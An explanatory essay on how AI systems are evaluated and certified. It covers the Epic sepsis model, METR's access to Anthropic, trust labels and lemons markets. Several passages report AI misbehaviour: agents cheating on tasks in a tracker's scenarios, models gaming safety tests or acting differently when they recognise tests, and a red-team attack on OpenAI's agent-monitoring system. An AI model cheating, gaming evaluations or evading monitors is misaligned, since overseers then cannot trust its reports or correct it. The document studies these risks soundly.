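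Multiplying the chances of passing each trial is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of 100 situations with ten runs each, and the system always behaves the same way in a given situation. The repeats add no information, so the evaluator effectively has 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, ten times higher. Most systems fall somewhere between this case and full independence, but an evaluator who has seen no failures can't tell where, because there are no failures to check for a pattern. It is safest to use the available trials on new situations instead of repeats.

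Failures in use can also happen at the same time. Thousands of companies may run the same model, and a new file format could trigger the same flaw for all of them on the same morning. The average failure rate would be no higher than if the failures had been spread over a year, but they would be much harder to cope with.

The calculation is even less reliable when someone is attacking the system. The rule of three assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as those in the test, but an attacker looks for inputs that fail. Even random prompts can succeed if the attacker tries enough of them. If the failure rate is 0.3%, the rule's upper limit after 1,000 clean trials, an attacker who makes 1,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers do better than random because they learn from near misses and share what works. For a system that people will attack,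 it is more useful to estimate how much effort it takes to find a failure, which evaluators do by attacking the system themselves. If their attacks fail, that shows only that they did not find a failure with the skill and time they had.

### The sepsis model

The best-known case of a test that did not match real use involves a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is best treated early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, offers hospitals a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it about four times out of five.

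Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model before anyone published a large independent test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right. It was also of little help with the patients doctors were slow to treat, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

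Much of the gap seems to come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores a patient received before sepsis set in. When they also counted scores from the three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. A score that rises after sepsis sets in may reflect what doctors have already noticed and started to do. Such a score improves the measured results but gives no early warning. The developer and the evaluator could both calculate correctly and still disagree, because they had different ideas of what the model was for.

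A hospital that relied on Epic's figure before 2021 made an assessment that was justified, in Schlicker and colleagues' sense, but probably inaccurate. The Michigan figure is local too, since it comes from one academic medical centre. A hospital with different patients or a different definition of sepsis could find that Epic's model performs better or worse.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital does before it switches the model on. Choosing another threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model could have raised it. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and was now advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using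 it.

Another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues (2024), retested the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. It had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and did no better than chance once the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect it. So even the first independent test had probably overstated the model's accuracy. Outside evaluators took three more years to test how well the model predicts sepsis before doctors suspect it, which is the comparison that matters most to a doctor.

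### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators of general-purpose models have a harder job than the Michigan researchers, who could look up which patients had developed sepsis. Nobody has a list of everything people will ask a chatbot or an agent to do.

Judging a system is difficult partly because the tests become too easy. An evaluator can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Mythos 5 made mistakes on METR's 38 tasks, such as misreading subtle instructions, but it did too well for METR to set a limit without more hard tasks. METR concluded from other evidence, including information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for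 AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

A good score can also mislead. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the published safety tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

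An evaluator's verdict on a model alone may not hold for the product a customer buys, because people increasingly use agents, which combine a model with software that gives it tools and instructions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said at a conference described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it has better software around it. But testing complete agents is expensive.

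### Ranking agents by how often they cheat

Outside tests are often better at ranking systems than at predicting how any of them will behave in use. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Among other things, the tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Agent's model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
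|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is too large to be explained by Gray Swan's choice of scenarios. If the scenarios count equally, a model must cheat in at least 13 of the 25 to reach 50.9%, and in at least 16 to reach 62.8%. Google has one model on each side of the gap, so a buyer would learn little about cheating from the developer's name.

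The order among the top three is less secure, because replacing a scenario or two might reverse the order of models that score 0.8% and 4.1%. The overall rate also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A customer could avoid the first model's weakness by not using it for one kind of task, but would have to watch the second model all the time.

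These percentages don't predict how often agents will cheat in actual use. To study cheating, evaluators have to build situations that make it possible and tempting. Most everyday tasks offer less opportunity, so the rates in use could be much lower. They could also be higher if agents cheat in ways that the scenarios don't include or the scoring misses. The table is quite useful for choosing the more honest of two agents, but a company that needs an agent to cheat less than once in 10,000 tasks can use it only to rule out agents that have obviously failed.

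### Evidence that expires

The rule of three bounds the failure rate of the system that the evaluator tested, under the conditions of the test. Suppose a company updates a model every month and an evaluator runs 1,000 clean trials on each version. If the failure rate has stayed the same through every update, the 12,000 clean trials from a year of testing put the bound at 0.025%. If the rate may have changed, only the 1,000 trials of the current version count towards its bound, which is still 0.3%.

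Evaluators can carry over some evidence from an old version of a system to a new one by rerunning the old test cases. If the new version passes 1,000 randomly chosen cases that the old version passed, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such cases have gone from pass to fail. This works less well if the developer has seen the cases, because the new version may have learned them.

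Conditions can change while the software stays the same, as they did for the sepsis model in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% as the hospitals filled with COVID patients and cancelled routine operations. Some of these alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the researchers did not measure how many were. Still, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April because too many were spurious. Even a careful test from 2019 would not have helped a doctor decide whether to believe an alert in 2020.

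Frontier AI models may be out of date by the time a review of them appears. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report covers the models the company had on July 15. Before that review appeared, METR had published summaries of its evaluations of two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that occasional audits cannot keep up with agents that change quickly and run in many places. They want AI assurance to follow cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring. Their framework ties each claim about a system to tests and operating records and updates the verdict as new results come in, so a failed control immediately counts against the claim it supports. They illustrate the framework by applying the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft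 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

Continuous monitoring would have shown the surge in sepsis alerts within days. It would have been much slower to reveal the missed cases, because patients who get no alert don't appear in the alert log, and somebody has to check their diagnoses to find them. Lupo and colleagues also used their own benchmark to rate their framework as ready for continuous use, so its accuracy in practice is still uncertain.

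### What different kinds of access reveal

Wong and colleagues needed nothing from Epic except the scores their hospital was already receiving. This is black-box access, in which an evaluator can give a system inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it with two other kinds of access.

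With white-box access, an evaluator can examine and alter the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether any prompt will get a model to explain how to build a weapon. With black-box access, the evaluator can only try different prompts. With the weights, the evaluator can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the probability of the forbidden answer, and keep the changes that raise it. The evaluator can also train the model a little further. If a few examples are enough to get it to do something it had always refused or failed to do, it probably already had the ability. White-box access is less useful for judging honesty because, as Smith and colleagues found, researchers have few confirmed examples of deception to check their observations against.

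Casper and colleagues call the other kind "outside-the-box" access. It covers training data, code, internal test results and other information about how the developer built and uses the system. An evaluator can use this information to learn whether the test questions were in the training data, or how many of a melanoma classifier's images showed dark skin. It can also reveal tests that the developer ran but chose not to publish. However, the evaluator depends on what the developer recorded and is willing to hand over.

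Documents can reveal problems that white-box access does not. An evaluator with the weights of a hiring system but no information on its use might never discover that a company applies it to jobs it was not built for. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors state what access they had, since a finding of no problems is weaker evidence if the auditor could only query the system. They also suggest protecting trade secrets through measures such as letting auditors work on the developer's premises.

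Anyone can get white-box access to a model whose weights are public, without asking permission. METR assessed open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, for example, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists those assessments as having had no company involvement. For closed models, evaluators have to negotiate access, and they may get quite different terms from the same company in the same year.

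METR's access to Anthropic's models and internal information varied in the second half of 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could test the model and read its reasoning for ten business days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then assessed part of the August report using only the company's internal version. METR got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and an arrangement that the company announced in October promised even more.

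| Assessment | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days of testing, 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the text |
| Misalignment section of the August report (October) | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part; redacted nothing |
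| Acceleration of research (November) | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, with about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Employee-like access (announced in October) | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; can require redactions in set categories |

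If a company can veto outside reviews, even those it leaves unchanged are weaker evidence, because the public may see only the ones it did not object to. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions before publication, and there is no reason to doubt them. But readers who know that a veto exists cannot tell how many critical reviews are missing, so a series of favourable ones should reassure them less.

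Evaluators can find weaknesses in a developer's argument from documents alone, without access to the model's weights. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used Anthropic's model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording, and said that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

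Noticing false evidence is harder. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company has brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. It aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

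Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, which compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR can publish what it finds. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic may require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but that Anthropic also decides what falls into them. METR therefore has less independence than a bank examiner, who has legal powers and can return without the bank's consent. METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, though METR takes no payment for its assessments. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, see less and have more limited rights to publish.

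OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for scheming), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems), and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays matter more here than in most fields because a finding about a model may be of little use once its successor is out.

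OpenAI began supporting outside tests of early versions of its models with GPT-4. Evaluators who work inside the company can also test safeguards that customers never see. METR's *Updates* describe an exercise in which a METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later announced that it had patched the ones that affected systems in use. Confirming this would take another visit, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR has not verified it.

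### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the fullest public example of what deep access adds to an outside evaluation. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters because a company that moves much faster has less time to notice and correct its mistakes.

The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup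 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold set for them.

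Anthropic's published wording was defensible if taken literally, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the public could not learn from it how close the estimate was to 2, or that the company itself thought the true figure might be higher than 2. Finding this out required access to both versions of the text, because testing the released models could not have revealed it.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), made a new estimate of the acceleration. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index had been rising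 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Access to unreleased models changed what this index appeared to show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who looked only at released models could explain the data as a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that the evidence changed their minds.

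Even with inside access, METR had limited evidence. It worked from records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence, given how badly software developers had judged their own speed in its earlier trial. It also estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but this was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

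Readers are in a much worse position than METR was, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts. The company could redact any non-public information from this study, not just the set categories in the October announcement. METR could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, so readers know roughly how much of the argument is missing, but they cannot check whether the missing part supports those conclusions.

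Some of the limits were on METR itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR has now published two reviews that contradict the company on automated research, so these pressures have not stopped it from disagreeing publicly, though outsiders cannot tell whether they have made its criticism milder.

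Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, says that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She sees this as a problem that more access would not solve. Epic had at least published an AUC, so the Michigan researchers knew what to calculate. If a company claims only that a risk is "low", two evaluators with the same documents can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

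A second evaluator with the same access could still catch errors in the first one's calculations, and OpenAI's four assessors might do this for one another where their scopes overlap. Their agreement would be more informative if each gathered evidence separately. If all four work from records the company selected, they may agree because they saw the same limited evidence, as strangers may when they watch the same short videotape.

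## Do labels, certificates and endorsements pass on accurate judgements?

Most people who use an AI system will never read an audit of it. They rely on a label, a colleague's recommendation, or their employer's decision to buy the system. Schlicker and colleagues call such evidence secondary cues, because it comes from somebody else's assessment. Primary cues, such as an error that the user notices, come from the system itself. Secondary cues save a lot of time, and most people lack the expertise to do without them. But they are only as accurate as the assessment behind them, and they can become less accurate as they pass from one person to the next.

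### From developer to user

Suppose a program checks heart sounds for signs of disease. Its developer tests it on recordings and publishes an accuracy figure. A certifier reads the figure, perhaps runs some tests of its own, and awards a label. A hospital's managers see the label and the price, buy the program and announce it to the staff. A doctor hears the announcement and notices that her colleagues already use it. At each step somebody judges the program by their own standards and produces a new cue for the next person. Cues also pass in the other direction, for example when a doctor's bug report leads the developer to change the program.

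Accuracy can suffer because the people in the chain have different standards. The developer may want the program to beat the best existing one on a benchmark, the certifier may want it to satisfy a regulator's list, and the managers may want it to save money. The doctor wants to miss as few sick patients as possible. The others may all be right by their own standards, but the doctor will be wrong if she takes the managers' enthusiasm to mean that the program meets hers. Something similar happened with WebTrust, a seal that vouched for an online shop's business and security practices. A 1999 study found that it raised consumers' expectations of the products.

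Information can also be lost between the developer and the certifier. Suppose the developer tests the heart program on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a faulty valve, and the program classifies all 1,000 as healthy. It is right 980 times, so its accuracy is 98%, but its recall (the share of sick patients it finds) is zero. A certifier who receives only the accuracy figure would have to test the program to discover that it misses every sick patient. The developer may have left out the recall figure without meaning any harm, since people also omit information to be brief or because a contract or privacy rule forbids them to share it.

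Sometimes the source means to mislead. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars produced fraudulent data in emissions tests. Officials could measure the exhaust correctly and still pass on a false conclusion to every buyer. A milder practice is "AI washing", or advertising AI that adds nothing to a product. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which claiming that a product used AI raised people's expectations of it, but the product worked exactly as before and people's measured performance did not improve. An audit of the product's performance would not have caught the misleading claim, because the product worked properly.

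### How much a label should change a user's mind

Suppose 60% of the systems on a market meet some standard. A certifier passes 95% of those and, by mistake, 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, 600 meet the standard and 570 of them get the label. Of the 400 that do not meet it, 80 also get the label. That makes 650 labelled systems, of which 570, or about 88%, meet the standard.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the user sees the label, the odds that a system meets the standard are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The label multiplies them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which gives odds of about 7.1 and again a probability of 88%. The same certifier would have the same multiplier in a market with different starting odds. If only 10% of systems there met the standard, the label would raise the probability to just 35%, and most labelled systems would not meet the standard.

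A missing label is also informative, but how much depends on who applied. If every developer had applied, only 30 of the 350 unlabelled systems, or 9%, would meet the standard. If only half of the good systems and half of the bad ones had applied, 47% of the unlabelled systems would meet it, which is not far below the original 60%.

A user might see the label, then read a favourable review, then hear a consultant recommend the system. If the reviewer and the consultant both relied on the certifier's test, they have added no information, and the probability is still 88%. A user who treats the three endorsements as independent will multiply the odds by 4.75 three times and arrive at 161 to 1, or a probability of more than 99%. That user thinks the chance of a bad system is less than one in 100 when it is about one in eight. Three independent tests of the same quality would have justified the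 higher figure. To know which figure is right, the user has to find out what each endorser tested personally, and endorsements rarely include that information.

### A robo-adviser with a certificate or a proof

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary certificate with a much stronger assurance, a mathematical proof that a program has a given property for every possible input. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. The rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation.

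One group met FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information about its quality. Another group read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that FinBot had been formally proven to work correctly. The last group met Holger Müller, a human adviser with a certificate. Participants went through a simulated interview about their experience and preferences, saw a portfolio of bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies, and decided how much to invest. Then they rated the adviser.

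| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust did not differ reliably between the three AI groups, F(2, 389) = 0.66. The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone produces values of around 1. The amount invested (F = 0.62) and participants' ratings of how dependable the adviser was did not differ reliably either.

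The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than without any assurance. Tausch and colleagues see this as a hint that proofs may affect behaviour without affecting the trust people report, but the evidence is weak. Participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people changing their minds can shift the median a lot, and a test based on the ranking of the investments found no reliable difference. The means were only about €4,300 apart. Because investments varied so widely, the true effect of the proof could plausibly be anything from a €3,000 decrease to a €12,000 increase.

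People did think they understood FinBot better when they were given an assurance. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 2.95 with no assurance, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof, although the study explained very little about what the proof involved.

News of results had a much larger effect. Half the participants learned that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the first group, a very large difference, and ratings of dependability were 4.91 against 3.42 on a seven-point scale. Tausch and colleagues consider this a poor use of evidence, since investment results depend on much besides an adviser's quality. They have a point, because an adviser who loses 3% a year while the market loses 10% has done well. However, participants were also told that a successful or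 unsuccessful investment strategy was one of the causes, so they had some reason to change their opinion of the adviser.

It is less clear that they were wrong to ignore the proof. Tausch and colleagues had in mind a proof that FinBot respects a client's risk preferences and goals, not that it makes money. An investor who mainly wants a good return could reasonably give such a proof little weight.

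The wording may also have cancelled the effect of the assurances. Participants in the certificate group read that TÜV had tested FinBot, and then that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Those in the proof group read that the proof did not guarantee appropriate standards and processes. Real labels rarely carry such disclaimers, so the study is weak evidence about labels without them. The money was also imaginary, and people who risk their own savings might read the wording more closely. The study did not record whether participants dismissed the assurances or overlooked them.

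### Why label experiments disagree

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In 12 interviews, people suggested that a label could ease worries about their data more than worries about how well the system worked.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. In the first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to select candidates. A label for trustworthy AI raised their trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and their intention to use such systems by 1.10 points. In the second experiment, with 232 people, a label that also listed the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI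 raised trust more than a plain label did. The plain label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as in the first experiment, although the system and the recruitment method were the same. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size.

By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the calculation above, since a label from a certifier who passes good and bad systems equally often has a multiplier of 1 and should not change anyone's trust. Of the seals studied, participants understood those for formal verification least and wanted them most.

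Differences in wording probably explain part of the disagreement. People who saw de Almeida's labels also read an explanation of what they meant. In the third experiment, they read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, so they could practically take their answer from the label when researchers asked whether they trusted the system. Tausch's participants read a disclaimer instead. People's initial trust in the system may matter as well. One theory is that labels help only systems that people do not yet trust much, and people tend to distrust AI that selects job applicants. But de Almeida's third experiment, with 846 people, mostly in Britain, found no reliable difference in the label's effect between a high-stakes system such as MyJob and a harmless one that recommends music. Initial distrust therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result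 also conflicts with the 2023 survey, which found a larger effect at high stakes.

The third experiment also tested how labels affect trust in systems without them. Some participants rated a labelled system and then an unlabelled one, while others rated two unlabelled systems. Everyone read that labels existed and that the unlabelled systems had not received one. People still trusted an unlabelled system less if they had just seen a labelled one. They had learned almost nothing new about the unlabelled system, so most of this drop looks like a contrast effect. A small company that cannot afford certification may therefore lose customers even if its product is good.

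None of these experiments can show whether labels make people's judgements more accurate. MyJob and FinBot do not exist, so they have no actual trustworthiness to compare with people's ratings. If a label raises trust by one point and half of the labelled systems deserve it, half of the buyers are worse informed than before.

Labels can also lower trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI that tended to agree with them. Some saw a label that disclosed this tendency, and some saw one about its impact on users. The label disclosing the tendency lowered trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw it trusted the AI less than about 57% of people who saw no label. Trust in the AI's performance fell by 0.11, below the smallest effect the researchers had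 decided in advance to count as meaningful. A plain notice that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. The labels did little to reduce the AI's influence on what people thought, and people still felt just as well understood by it.

A label may also make people lose more trust when a system fails. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarises an experiment in which people lost more trust in an unreliable system if it had a certificate, because it violated their expectations more. Tausch and colleagues looked for this effect after a failed investment and found no clear sign of it. If the effect exists, it gives honest developers a reason not to oversell a certificate, but it doesn't protect the first customers, who rely on the system before its failures are known.

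### Labels that improve choices

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested people's choices in a small artificial market, where the researchers knew how good each AI system was. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were "lemons", or poor-quality products. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which reflected how well its accuracy would carry over to new cases. Some participants saw neither score, and some saw only the accuracy score.

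Without any information about the systems, people relied on AI too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only a little from round to round. When they could see accuracy scores, they avoided most of the lemons, which improved results enough to offset twice as many lemons in the market. The scores changed which systems people chose but not how often they used AI. This partial disclosure helped less when most of the systems were lemons.

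A further group saw both scores in the market with the most lemons. This gave them all the information they needed, and they avoided the bad systems. But they handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time, and they earned around 20% less than if they had always used a good one. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason they didn't hand over more, and argue that simple rules people can act on may work better than long reports.

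Experience on a real marketplace supports keeping labels simple. *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026), an interview published by the American Marketing Association, describes a platform that showed a badge for good sellers and kept detailed ratings on their profile pages. Fewer than 1% of buyers looked at the ratings. The platform improved matters by building more relevant data into the badge. Buyers are probably no more likely to read a 200-page audit linked from an AI label, so the label itself should state what they most need to know.

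### Lemons, signals and paid certifiers

The term "lemons" comes from the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 how a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Suppose a reliable AI system is worth $100,000 to a customer and costs $80,000 to supply, while an unreliable one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If 60% of systems are reliable and the customer can't tell which, a system is worth an average of 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 40,000 = $76,000 to the customer, which is less than a reliable one costs to supply. Makers of reliable systems leave the market or stop spending money on reliability, and customers soon offer no more than $40,000. This outcome is worse overall because the sale of an unreliable system creates only $10,000 of value, compared with $20,000 for a reliable one.

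In theory, companies with good systems could distinguish themselves by disclosing their quality. The company with the best system has reason to publish its results. Customers then think less of those that stay silent, so the second-best company publishes too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that customers can verify what companies publish and that publishing costs nothing, and neither is true of AI. Erlei and colleagues observe that sellers publish selectively, hide bad news or make their products hard to compare. Documenting a system's weaknesses also helps the company's competitors and anyone who wants to sue it.

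A good label can restore a market for reliable systems. With the certifier described earlier, 88% of labelled systems are reliable, so a labelled system is worth about $92,600 to a customer, which is more than the $80,000 it costs to supply a reliable one. The label is a costly signal, which separates good systems from bad as long as getting a bad system certified costs more than the label is worth. A formal proof should be especially hard to fake, because a false claim has no valid proof, however much the supplier spends.

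Certifiers paid by the developers they judge may make passing too easy, because a certifier who fails many systems may lose clients to a more lenient rival. Standards can slip even without bribery if certifiers settle doubtful cases in the client's favour. In the example, once the certifier passes more than about 71% of the unreliable systems, a labelled system is worth less than $80,000 to a customer and the market fails again.

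A label is weaker evidence of reliability when developers can choose their certifier, even if every certifier is honest. Suppose there are five certifiers, each wrongly passes 20% of unreliable systems, and their mistakes are independent. The maker of an unreliable system can apply to one after another until one passes it. The chance of getting at least one label is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Reliable systems almost always get one. A customer who sees a label should now put the probability that the system is reliable at 69% instead of 88%. A labelled system is then worth about $81,400, which barely covers the cost of making a reliable one, before testing costs. Certifiers could prevent this by publishing every application, including the failures, so that customers could see when a pass followed four refusals.

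Evidence from other industries is somewhat encouraging. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that restaurants became cleaner when they had to display their hygiene grades, and that customers moved to restaurants with better grades. But when American health authorities published report cards on hospitals and doctors, some providers improved their scores by avoiding the sickest patients. An AI developer could similarly seek certification only for easy uses. Most of this evidence also concerns products much simpler than AI systems and easier for a regulator to inspect.

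### A proposal for independent certification

In July 2026 the Digital Trust Council published *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a detailed case for an AI label of this kind. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI market is already turning into a market for lemons, because companies that invest in safety cannot prove it and customers therefore treat all claims with the same suspicion. They cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with better practices were likely to be more successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

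Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act, an international management standard and a safety benchmark. Most were good at checking whether a company had suitable procedures, but none required evidence that a system benefited the people it was supposed to serve. Only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gave the market a strong signal.

Under one proposal, an independent body would certify AI systems as people actually use them and publish results that buyers can easily understand and compare. It would keep checking systems after release and look for benefits as well as harms. Similarly, experts in an interview study that OwnYourAI summarises wanted certifiers of medical AI to test the doctor and the system together. The proposed certificates would come in tiers, like those of the American LEED scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. A company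 could earn the lowest tier with evidence it already has, but would need stronger proof of good outcomes for higher tiers.

One objection is that nobody can yet measure all this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that the leading companies already produce plenty of evidence, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that a certifier would mainly have to standardise and verify it. This answers only part of the objection. Elsewhere they criticise the usual tests for measuring models in isolation and missing what happens in real use. Confirming that a benchmark score is genuine would not show how the system performs in a particular hospital. Buyers would therefore learn little more from the lowest tier than from existing schemes.

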